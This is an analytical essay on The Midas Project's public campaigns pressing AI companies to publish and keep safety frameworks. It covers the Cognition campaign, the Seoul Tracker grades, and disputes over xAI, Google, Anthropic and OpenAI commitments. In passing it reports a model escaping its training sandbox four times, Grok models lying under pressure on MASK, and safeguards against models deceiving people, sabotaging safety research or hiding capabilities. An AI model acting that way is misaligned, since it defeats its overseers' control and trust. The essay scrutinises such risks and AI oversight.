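# The Midas Project and its public pressure campaigns on AI companies

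## The argument for putting public pressure on AI companies

The Midas Project is a small American nonprofit that tries to change how AI companies handle safety by publicly exposing those that lag behind their rivals or break their own promises. Tyler Johnston founded it in early 2024 and announced it that June on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The name refers to the mythical king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found he could not eat. The Midas Project credits the comparison to Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, among others, who use it to warn about powerful systems with badly specified goals. The organisation describes itself as pro-technology, and it refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders.

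In a funding request later in 2024, The Midas Project said its budget since the summer had been under $25,000. Johnston was its only full-time employee, and about 60 people were on its platform for online activism. He hoped to raise another $119,000, and said that some institutional funders found such adversarial work hard to support because of the legal and reputational risk.

Johnston came to AI from animal welfare. He studied English literature at Harvard, interned for a summer at the Good Food Institute researching investment in alternative proteins, and took his first job at The Humane League, a group that campaigns for better treatment of farmed chickens, on the team that deals directly with food companies. While in that job, he told Amber, a freelance writer who was interviewing effective altruists about their careers, that he expected to stay in animal advocacy. He also doubted that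 a public outreach campaign on AI risk would be useful, saying, "I don't know if we're ready for that."

### How a corporate campaign works

A corporate campaign puts organised public pressure on a named company to make a specific change, and ends when the company agrees. The Humane League turned to this method after years of handing out leaflets about veganism. Johnston told Amber that persuading a dozen executives is easier than persuading ten million shoppers.

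Campaigners first write to the company privately, tell it that a reform is possible and that customers want it, and answer detailed questions, such as how one type of hen housing compares with another. Some executives are sympathetic. If the outreach fails, the group goes public with demonstrations, opinion pieces in the local paper and posts on social media, and continues until the bad publicity costs the company more than the reform would. Then it approaches the company's competitors and points to what happened. They can avoid a campaign by making the change first, so a campaign against one company can lead to pledges from hundreds.

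The argument assumes that a company gives in when it expects refusing to hurt it at least as much as complying would. Campaigners can therefore increase the harm from refusing or ask for something easier to grant. They also need a reputation for persistence, because a company that expects them to lose interest will wait. In the 2024 funding request, Johnston suggested that AI companies do not take the threat seriously until campaigns reach a critical mass. That is plausible, but it makes early failures hard to interpret, because a campaign that achieves nothing may be too small, or the method may not work on AI companies at all.

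The Midas Project first asked for safety frameworks, documents in which AI companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. For example, a company might test whether a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon and promise that, if it can, the company will not release it without certain safeguards. Anthropic published an early framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In May 2024, a month before The Midas Project's launch, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. The organisation's first target, the coding start-up Cognition, had published no such framework.

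### The case in the launch post

In The Midas Project's June 2024 post, Johnston wrote that the risks of AI are at least partly the result of a market failure, in which ordinary buying and selling leads to a bad outcome. Competition forces even the companies most worried about safety to move fast and cut corners. Consumers broadly think that the risks are serious and that the industry should slow down, but they do not connect this belief with the products they use every day. They also lack what game theorists call a Schelling point, an obvious option that people can converge on without coordinating, so a customer who wanted to reward the more careful company would not know where to start.

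An economist would probably add the more standard diagnosis that much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people who never bought it. A public campaign can inform customers, but it cannot make them pay to protect strangers unless they already care about strangers. Many people did evidently care about the hens.

Regulation is the usual answer to a market failure, and Johnston called it the most promising solution for AI safety. But he argued against relying on it because governments were moving too slowly and the field was "pre-paradigmatic," meaning nobody knew exactly which guardrails would be most useful. Even a quick legislature would therefore have had trouble deciding what to require.

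The uncertainty about guardrails is also a problem for campaigners, because a campaign needs a precise demand. Before he started the organisation, Johnston worried that AI companies would happily sign vague promises, much as food companies like to declare a commitment to animal welfare but are far more reluctant to name the standard they will meet. Chicken campaigners had faced a similar problem when they did not yet know which slower-growing breeds were best. They got companies to promise to use whatever breeds a trusted certifier approved once its research was done. AI safety had no such certifier, so the launch post settled for asking laggards to adopt an "industry-standard" policy. That demand is at least concrete, but the leading AI companies had largely written the standard themselves.

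Without legal requirements, companies decide for themselves how much safety to provide. Johnston hoped for a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety to win public trust. He did not think they had enough incentive to do so yet, and public pressure was meant to create it. It is easier to see how pressure would improve the worst companies than the best. Shaming a company for having no safety framework gives it a reason to write one, but a company that already has a decent framework has no obvious reason to write a better one.

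Johnston argued in 2024 that companies would have three reasons to keep a voluntary promise even if it became expensive. Breaking it would make a company look untrustworthy to its staff, its partners and regulators, and large organisations find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once they exist. He also suggested, tentatively and without examples to hand, that a company which has used its safety practices to win over customers or investors may face legal claims if it drops them. The first reason only works if somebody notices the breach and objects publicly, so the argument depends on having a watchdog after the promise as much as before it.

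Johnston presented this approach as filling a gap between two kinds of activism. Some activists dismissed self-regulation as "safety washing", a way for companies to look responsible. Others made all-or-nothing demands, such as a global moratorium on AI development. He thought much of this work valuable and was then a volunteer and board member at PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, so he was not arguing against a moratorium. Animal advocacy has a similar division of labour. Compassion in World Farming works closely with industry, The Humane League applies pressure, and more radical groups such as Direct Action Everywhere go further. Still, combining incremental campaigns with calls for a moratorium is slightly uncomfortable. If a moratorium is needed, a company that adopts the industry standard has done much too little, yet its agreement to do so ends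 the campaign.

Johnston also wrote that public advocacy had played a major role in stopping the widespread adoption of genetically modified crops and nuclear power, despite huge financial incentives to develop them. He used this as evidence that public pressure can overcome such incentives, but conceded that the advocacy had probably gone much further than was good for society. He did not think that AI safety was repeating the mistake, mostly because he considers AI "unprecedented and uniquely dangerous", and added that history would judge.

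That defence is weak, since many people who marched against nuclear power would have said the same about reactors. A better one is that the campaigns make demands with an end point, such as publishing a testing policy, whereas a movement that wants a technology gone has no reason to stop at any particular safeguard. But campaigners do not control what the public concludes from their publicity. The protests against nuclear power and genetically modified crops also worked differently from a corporate campaign. Much of their effect came through governments that withheld permits and approvals, so they are better evidence that protest changes law than that it changes what companies promise.

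### The cage-free precedent

The launch post's main example was cage-free eggs. The Humane League, Mercy For Animals and similar groups had threatened to expose companies that bought eggs from hens in battery cages, which led virtually all US food companies to pledge to stop. Johnston described the mechanism as simple, saying that most people already disliked the cages and campaigners connected that dislike with the eggs at their local fast food chain.

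The share of American hens kept cage-free rose several times over in the same years, though the sources differ somewhat on the starting point. Johnston told Amber that the share had risen only from 3% to 5% before 2015, and then reached 36% by the time of their conversation. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026), a summary of a campaigners' report, puts it at 48% in May 2026, up from 10% a decade earlier.

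Pledges are easier to count. In 2024 the Open Wing Alliance, the coalition behind much of this work, published *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled*, which counted nearly 2,600 commitments worldwide and 1,199 companies that had finished switching to cage-free eggs. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reported that companies had met 92% of the commitments with 2024 deadlines.

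These percentages leave out every pledge that has not yet fallen due. The 1,199 companies that had finished by the 2024 count amount to about 46% of all commitments, not 89%. The rate also counts a small café chain the same as a supermarket giant, so it would overstate progress for hens if the biggest buyers were the slowest. The 92% does not cover the many companies that chose 2025 as their deadline, and the early signs for those are mixed. The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) lists companies by name because "many corporate cage-free commitments are past due", even though most had given themselves a full decade.

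Companies also faced legal pressure. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the evidence on corporate outreach, notes that the European Union banned battery cages from 2012 and that ten US states have banned the cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. Some companies may have promised only what the law was about to require, so it is uncertain how much credit the campaigns deserve. This weakens Johnston's case that pressure works while regulation is missing, but it fits rather well with the idea that voluntary changes and laws reinforce each other.

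The best-known estimate of cost-effectiveness comes from Saulius Šimčikas, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, who calculated in 2019 that corporate campaigns affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life for every dollar spent. "Affected" means that a bird lives in better conditions, which may still be poor. Even the low end of the range looks like good value. Johnston called the campaigns one of the most cost-effective interventions in the movement's history, but acknowledged in the same footnote that it was an open question how many companies would keep their word.

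Another limit of the farm-animal precedent is that companies changed how they keep hens without shrinking the industry. Lewis Bollard, who directs large grants to farm-animal groups, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the number of animals on factory farms still grows by about 2% a year. An AI company could likewise publish an excellent testing policy and go on building more powerful models as fast as before. That would be acceptable to someone who wants better precautions, but not to someone who thinks the speed is the danger.

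### What AI companies are afraid of

In the comments under the launch post, one EA Forum reader challenged the analogy. As far as the reader knew, animal campaigns had only changed the behavior of companies that sell to consumers. Cognition sells its autonomous coding agent to businesses. The reader also thought that AI companies, unlike food companies, worry much less about their public image than about restrictive regulation and losing employees to rivals. That suggested a campaign aimed more at staff, policymakers and investors than at the public.

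Johnston replied that animal groups had succeeded most in foodservice, which sells to other businesses by running canteens for hospitals and universities. A foodservice company has few customers, and each is worth a lot. If campaigners persuade one university to move a contract worth millions to a supplier with higher standards, that hurts the company far more than a few thousand angry shoppers would. Public opinion still drives the process, he added, since the university cares about its supplier's practices partly because of its students.

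The reader objected that the real target in such cases was the hospital or the university, which does serve the public. Johnston thought this stretched the word "target", which he defined as the institution that campaigners name and that can end the campaign by agreeing to the demand. He argued that businesses that sell to other businesses are "one degree removed" from public opinion, and so not insulated from it. He also cited Chicken Watch, a tally of corporate pledges, which listed 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. He acknowledged that some of these manufacturers sell under their own brands in shops, but said that others, such as the poultry producer Perdue Farms, clearly sell to businesses. The reader conceded the point, writing "I stand corrected."

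The reader was right to concede the factual point, but it tells us less about AI than the exchange suggests. The figure of 586 combines the two types of manufacturer, and it counts promises, whether or not companies kept them. The May 2026 report that BriefGlance summarised later found a stark divide in foodservice between companies that openly fulfil their egg pledges and those that lag.

More importantly, the foodservice example depends on a student who sees the eggs and cares about the cages. It is hard to say who has that role when a bank buys a coding agent, since the bank's customers may never learn which tool its programmers use. The bank can also change egg suppliers without losing much, but if it switches to a more careful AI company with a weaker product, its programmers have to work with a worse tool every day.

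Giving in to a campaign may also cost AI companies more than it cost food companies. Switching to cage-free eggs raises the cost of one ingredient by a known percentage. Before he founded The Midas Project, Johnston worried that the cost of a delay in the AI race might have no such limit, since a rival's new chatbot had been enough to alarm Google, which then held more than 90% of web search. If so, a campaign would have to do enormous damage before a company found it cheaper to adopt a serious safeguard. He later became less sure, with good reason. When a tiny lead is worth a fortune, it is also worth a fortune to avoid a scandal that delays a company by a few weeks or drives away a few key engineers. The cost of giving in and the cost of resisting both grow with the stakes, and we can't tell from the egg campaigns which grows faster. A campaign can avoid this problem by demanding something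 inexpensive, such as publishing a policy, but that would change less.

Johnston never really disputed the other half of the objection, about employees and regulators, and called the advice "well-taken". In the funding request, he himself listed the risk that The Midas Project's work might polarise staff at AI companies and put them off safety concerns among the strongest arguments against supporting it. If employees are the main source of leverage, a campaign that makes them defensive is counterproductive.

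### From policies to transparency

Another reader of the launch post asked why the organisation's website did not say who ran it, since it might be a competitor of the company it was attacking. Johnston answered that he was the founder, that public filings would show the leadership and funding, and that campaign groups commonly keep their contributors private because the work can make powerful enemies. Another commenter pointed out that the groups Johnston had cited as examples were big and long-established, and that a new group would gain credibility, especially with policymakers, by naming its people.

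By late 2025, transparency had become central to Johnston's own case against the companies. He discussed it on 27 November in *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Much of the conversation concerned the OpenAI Files, his organisation's collection of documented concerns about OpenAI, and the subpoenas that followed. About twenty minutes covered transparency, how to measure and audit it, and how to price risk. According to the episode's summary, Johnston holds that transparency is crucial while technical solutions to AI safety remain elusive, and that public pressure can effectively challenge much larger companies.

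This version of the argument holds up better under uncertainty about guardrails, because a campaigner who does not know which safeguard works can still reasonably demand to see what a company tests for and what it found. Disclosure also burdens a company less than delaying a product, so a small group has some chance of making refusal worse for the company than agreeing. The weakness of this version is that information has no effect unless somebody acts on it. A customer who learns of a missing test may not care, and a regulator may lack the power to respond.

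In a later account of its method, The Midas Project describes mobilising "employees, customers, and civil-society allies" against companies that backtrack, and publishing scorecards and memos for regulators and investors as well as the public. These are nearly the same audiences that the sceptical reader had recommended in 2024.

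## The 2024 campaign against Cognition

The Midas Project began its first campaign in the same week that it announced its existence. On 13 June, Johnston (2024) wrote in *Announcing The Midas Project* that Cognition had told the public "virtually nothing" about how, or even whether, it checked its product for misuse and other unintended outcomes.

Cognition was less than a year old and had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of $2 billion. Its product, Devin, was an autonomous coding agent that could write code, run it and browse the web without a person directing each step. Devin was less impressive than its publicity suggested. The AI Agent Index's *Devin*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents that MIT hosts, reports that the agent solved 13.86% of tasks on SWE-Bench, a test that uses real bug reports from open-source software. Johnston acknowledged in a footnote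 that Cognition's marketing had been misleading, but he thought informed observers still considered Devin "very capable and high-risk".

An unreliable agent can still do harm. If a chatbot writes a malicious script, a person still has to run it, but Devin could run the script itself. Johnston gave no such details, writing only that it "should go without saying" that coding agents carry unique risks, some speculative and some already possible. This was a weakness in a campaign about testing, because Cognition could not have learned from the post which dangers to test for.

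### The demand and the tools

Like the egg campaigners, The Midas Project first contacted the company privately, but Cognition answered none of its emails. The Midas Project then publicly called on Cognition to release a safety framework, which it called an "industry-standard evaluation-based safety policy". It said in its launch post that nearly all the leading AI companies had released such a policy or at least announced one.

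But those companies train their own models, while in 2024 Devin ran on models built by others. The AI Agent Index describes Devin's models as "variable, including OpenAI o1". Cognition could reasonably have answered that testing o1 was OpenAI's job. However, only Cognition could test the whole agent, with its browser, code editor and command line, before customers used it. A demand written for an agent company would have asked for that testing.

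Even by the end of 2025, few agent companies had published such tests. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 agents up to that date. Of the 13 agents that researchers identified as the most autonomous, only four had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. One of the researchers complained that developers publish reassuring frameworks but little of the evidence "needed to actually understand the risks". Cognition might therefore have met the campaign's demand in full without showing outsiders how Devin behaved.

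Supporters could sign a petition, share the campaign page on Twitter, or join an online "action hub" that gave them small tasks. When a reader without social media accounts asked how to help, Johnston replied that the hub had a task emailing and calling particular stakeholders, and that he also needed people to recruit volunteers and write.

The hub's 60 or so users could briefly annoy a company, but they had much less leverage than a university threatening to move its catering contract. Cognition also did not make Devin generally available until 10 December 2024, so for the first six months of the campaign most people who disliked the company's silence could not put pressure on it by refusing to buy the product.

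### The choice of target

Johnston said in the comments that he had picked Cognition because it made high-risk systems, was "way behind the curve on safety issues", and was small enough that it could not ignore a campaign. He said that winning against a bigger company would probably take more resources, and that he wanted to build a reputation and a supporter base first. Animal groups had grown in the same way, he added, starting with local restaurants that served foie gras and working up to campaigning against McDonald's over its eggs. He hoped to reach bigger companies faster than they had because AI left less time.

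The comparison with restaurants is imperfect because a local restaurant depends on people who live nearby and can see a picket line. A start-up with hundreds of millions of dollars from investors can go a long time without pleasing the public, however few people it employs. Cognition was small compared with OpenAI but still much larger than The Midas Project, which had one full-time employee.

The EA Forum reader who had asked the question thought it made much more sense to target the companies that train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. The reader understood Cognition to be more of a "wrapper," a company that built software around someone else's model and perhaps trained it further, using less than about 1% of the computing power used to train the original.

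One of the reader's reasons concerned scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people who control it. The reader argued that much of that danger comes from companies using their own models internally to do AI research, and a wrapper company has no such model. Johnston basically agreed that the foundation model developers mattered more. The reader's argument is still the best reason to have started elsewhere, and Johnston's answer about resources explains why he could not act on it yet but does not rebut it.

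The reader was also unsure whether faster progress in scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, was good or bad for safety. Johnston admitted that he had not thought much about this. The uncertainty is a weak objection to this campaign, which asked Cognition to test its agent and took no position on how quickly the company should improve it.

The remaining reason was a prediction that large AI companies would want to build their own agents for AI research, so firms like Cognition would eventually either sell to a bigger company or become irrelevant. The reader acknowledged that the campaign might still be useful if a bigger company bought Cognition, presumably because a safety policy could survive the sale.

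So far the prediction has failed badly. In *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion*, Rojas (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $26 billion in May 2026, $48 billion in September and $78 billion in December, 39 times its valuation at the start of the campaign. Cognition (2026) puts its annualised revenue above $1.4 billion and lists among its customers Goldman Sachs, NASA, the US Navy and Citi, where 14,000 engineers have Devin. The reader was right that the large AI companies would build their own coding agents, but Cognition grew alongside them.

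The "wrapper" label has proved more accurate, but it matters less than it seemed to. Bloomberg Government's *AI Coder 'Devin' Aims to Modernize Government Systems* (2026) describes products that run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Cognition's own. Even Cognition's own models are built on other developers' models. The company's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that it made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

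Further training can change what a model can do. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (November 2026) reports that the new model scored 80% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, compared with 36.1% for SWE-2, released eleven weeks earlier. Both models started from Kimi K3, so the difference comes from Cognition's own work, and a safety test of Kimi K3 would have missed it. This is a good argument for asking companies like Cognition for evaluations. The argument was weaker in 2024, when Devin's abilities depended mostly on models that other companies had trained.

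### What the campaign got

In the later funding request, Johnston credited the campaign with one response from the company, the release of an acceptable use policy. The changelog in Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* dates the first version to 4 September 2024, twelve weeks after the campaign's launch.

Johnston had asked for rules that would bind the company, whereas an acceptable use policy sets rules for customers. Cognition's current policy forbids people to use its products to create malware or launch attacks that knock websites offline, and encourages them to have a human review the code. It does not say whether Cognition has tested how well Devin can write malware, or what the company would do if the results were alarming. The AI Agent Index still recorded Devin's safety policies as "Unknown" and its safety evaluations as "None".

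It is doubtful that the campaign produced even this. Cognition's *Privacy policy* carries the same date, 4 September 2024, which suggests that the start-up was preparing its legal documents before opening its product to the public. The campaign may have sped up that work or added to it. The dates are consistent with either explanation, and Johnston gave no further evidence for his.

Cognition does not appear to have published a safety framework since. In December 2026 its website linked to terms of service, a code of conduct, a security page and the acceptable use policy, but not to a safety framework. Cognition also runs a "Trust Center" covering security, privacy and compliance, where customers must sign a non-disclosure agreement before they can read the documents. These offer the assurances that corporate buyers such as banks want about protecting their data, but do much less to protect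 other people if someone uses a customer's agent to attack them.

Cognition has changed its practice more than its policies. Its SWE-2.1 announcement said that the company had attacked its own training set-up to look for weaknesses, and had built a test in which the model tries to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment where it trains. The system alerts the researchers if the model succeeds, which happened four times during training, each time through a vulnerability that the company's own search had missed. Cognition released the model with safeguards against the most harmful uses and planned a more permissive version for its security product. Earlier that month, *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) said that Cognition would not yet let the public download SWE-2 Flash, because attackers could use its hacking skills too.

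This is a good part of what a safety framework would contain, and more than many companies disclose. But each announcement covers one model and focuses mainly on cybersecurity, and Cognition has not committed in any of them to doing the same next time. The company also has commercial reasons for the work. About a fifth of Devin sessions now involve security, and a high hacking score is a selling point for a product that finds vulnerabilities. In the announcements, Cognition mentions a recent surge in cyberattacks but not The Midas Project. After more than two years, we would need some positive evidence to credit the campaign with any of this work.

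### Johnston's own verdict

The Midas Project requested funding late in 2024 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site where other users can question applicants in public. Johnston wrote there that he did not think the Cognition campaign had "yet been strong enough", and that the group had no strong record on its key goal of causing important changes in how AI companies govern themselves and evaluate risk.

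In 2024 the group also co-led a petition that accused OpenAI of slowly abandoning its original safety and nonprofit mission, joined a campaign with the advocacy group Accountable Tech to make social media companies limit political deepfakes, and started monitoring changes to AI companies' policies. Johnston thought the group had used its $25,000 and some volunteers to lay foundations that other new organisations needed ten times the budget to build.

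Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on long-term risks. This was about a fifth of what he had requested in that round, and he received no feedback explaining why. He was now seeking the remaining $119,000 to hire a co-founder or programme director first, then a full-time campaigner, and then contractors to improve the website he had built himself. Another $30,000 would pay for the first hire. The group had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year.

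Johnston blamed the weak results on the group's size, which was still below the critical mass he thought a campaign needs. If he is right, small donations achieve little unless enough of them arrive together, and donors needed some idea of where that threshold lay, which Johnston could not give them. He had chosen Cognition because it seemed small enough for a new group to influence, but the campaign had little effect on it. Either the threshold was higher than he had thought, or Cognition's small size did not make it easy to influence.

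More pressure would also increase the risk of alienating staff at AI companies, though Johnston offered no evidence on how likely this was. Targeting a laggard like Cognition probably limits the damage, since engineers at more careful companies have little reason to feel insulted by the criticism. A petition against OpenAI would be riskier because it employed many people who already worried about safety and might have become allies.

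Institutions were wary, so the group depended on individual donors. This gave more weight to the complaint on the EA Forum that its website named neither its team nor its funders. Johnston defended the privacy partly as a way to shield contributors from online "e/accs", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He was open to adding a page about the leadership but thought it premature while he was still assembling a leadership team. A reader replied that anyone hostile could find the names in a minute of searching.

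The reader had the stronger argument, at least about leaders and funders. Volunteers have a stronger claim to privacy, but a group that criticises a company for not answering basic questions should be quick to answer such questions about itself. Johnston did at least reply to his critics, which Cognition had not done.

In the June comments he had said that he did not plan to let up until his campaigns had won, but he was more cautious in the funding request. Without signs of clear impact, he wrote, the group would at some point consider closing or moving to "adjacent issues/strategies", and he might rather close it than run it at its current size indefinitely. That follows from the idea of a critical mass, because a group that stays below the threshold spends its donors' money for nothing. Publishing this was also awkward for a campaigner, since any company he targeted could read it and decide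 to wait.

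## Tracking whether companies keep their safety promises

Johnston's 2024 argument depended on somebody noticing when a company broke a promise. The Midas Project tries to notice by keeping two public records. The Seoul Tracker is a report card on one promise that sixteen companies made together, and Watchtower logs changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them.

### The Seoul Tracker

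The shared promise dates from 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set "red lines", levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable, and explain what the company would do as a model approached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model.

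One EA Forum user welcomed the announcement but doubted that anyone would check the results. The user wrote that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained and mostly remembered which companies had one.

The Seoul Tracker gives each company a letter grade based on The Midas Project's list of five components of the promise. The Midas Project (2025) announced the first results nine days after the deadline. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to publicly fulfil at least one component. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

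Six companies had fulfilled every component, but none earned more than a B-. The main reason seems to be vagueness. The Midas Project found that all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had vague and incomplete risk thresholds. But it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

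When Johnston presented the tracker on LessWrong, a rationalist discussion site, he wrote, "Don't take the grades too seriously," and described them as one opinionated take on the policies. The Midas Project left this warning out of its press release, so journalists who saw only the release could easily have mistaken the grades for objective measurements.

Johnston's comments on the frameworks' escape clauses were more useful than his grades. Meta had promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston wrote that with a disclaimer like that, a company might as well promise a million-dollar cheque to anyone who asks. Google had written that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Johnston objected, sarcastically, that nothing in the Seoul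 commitments let companies abandon their promises if others were doing worse.

Google's clause is easier to defend than Meta's. If one developer holds back a dangerous capability and a rival sells it, the public is not much safer. But such a clause undermines the hoped-for race to the top, because every company can wait for the others to move first. Johnston saw little sign of that race. He wrote that both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped, and that the frameworks differed mostly in how vague they were.

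Others reached similar conclusions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every competitor's best practices would score 54%, three times the median. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the number of signatories had grown to twenty by December 2025, but only twelve companies had published a policy, and Mistral was still not among them.

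The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers more of what companies do, including their governance and technical research, but its top results are similar. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so bad grades do not reliably shame companies into improving.

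### The Watchtower cases

In March 2025 The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted from its website a set of commitments that it and other companies had made to the Biden administration in July 2023, including testing models before release and investing in cybersecurity. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them. Anthropic's website now has a page on its voluntary commitments that cites the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct. The case was minor, since deleting a web page does not break a promise, but The Midas Project did get a public reassurance from a senior executive.

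xAI's conduct was worse. In February 2025 it published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders, and it gave itself until 10 May to finish. It missed that date and published a fuller version in August. This version contained an unusually precise rule, that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure.

One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 essay for The Midas Project's newsletter. xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is, if anything, more dangerous when it acts as an agent. xAI's answer looks like an excuse, because the company could have written an exception for coding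 models into its framework a week earlier.

xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it is the rate of lying, which is why the model came in just under the limit. A rule that lets through a model that lies in almost half of its tests is not much of a safeguard, even when the company obeys it.

The case against Google depends more on inference. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

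When The Midas Project asked where the evaluations were, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model still applied. When pressed, the spokesperson added that extra safety tests had shown the model to be safe. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which describes the model and its test results. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on an unannounced new model for seven days.

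The timing is suggestive but not proof, and Google may well have done the extra tests. Its first answer was still poor, because the framework refers to an increase in performance, and the score had more than doubled regardless of the underlying model.

### Anthropic rewrites its own rules

Later in February 2026, Anthropic openly changed its rules. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

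Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by saying that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The people assessing a model knew that an alarming result could halt the company while its rivals kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". His reasoning resembles that of the Google clause Johnston had mocked a year earlier.

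Karnofsky raises a serious problem for campaigners, since a stricter promise can make a company's tests less trustworthy. On the EA Forum, one defender of the change also argued that the original RSP was always meant to be a first version. The defender wrote that companies will be afraid to admit mistakes if critics treat every loosening as dishonourable.

But Anthropic could have dealt with the pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Instead it removed the most burdensome consequence of crossing one. The Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, described the change as part of a race to the bottom and said that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind now had a robust commitment against releasing AIs that they themselves judged highly dangerous. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that all three companies and Meta had weakened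 or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

This is the hardest case for Johnston's 2024 argument that reputation, staff and established procedures would hold a company to an expensive promise. Anthropic had the strongest safety reputation in the industry, yet it gave up its most demanding promise. In July 2024, a month after The Midas Project's launch, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that such policies on their own "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". The pressures Johnston listed may do more to stop a company from secretly breaking a rule than from openly rewriting it.

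California's SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, either. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic had endorsed the bill. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, and it describes the RSP as its "voluntary safety policy". According to Gallagher, the compliance framework is much thinner and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could therefore drop the promise without changing the framework that the law obliges it to follow.

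### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

OpenAI had not separated its legal duties from its ambitions in this way, which left it more exposed. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, The Midas Project alleged that the release violated SB 53.

The allegation is based on one clause in OpenAI's framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the clause requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI did put in place separate safeguards against criminals who misuse the model.

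OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, says the company had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months but reviewed the activity only after the fact. It admits that this monitoring gave too little protection to be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on the risks of using a model internally.

OpenAI said the clause did not apply. In a note near the end of the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the clause's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards before internal use of any model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that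 the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can hack but loses track of a long task is less likely to succeed in escaping or sabotaging research. But critics did not think the text allowed that reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into the company's explanations and found them unconvincing.

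The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, arguing that OpenAI fails even on its own reading. The company had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it could not rule out that the model had it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI treated the model as High without definitive evidence because it could not rule that out, but for autonomy it took the lack of evidence as a reason to go ahead.

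This is the strongest argument against OpenAI, because it does not depend on how one reads the disputed clause. A court would still have to decide whether the framework obliges OpenAI to apply the same caution to autonomy. The Midas Project also argued, more simply, that a company that finds its rules unclear should clarify them before the release.

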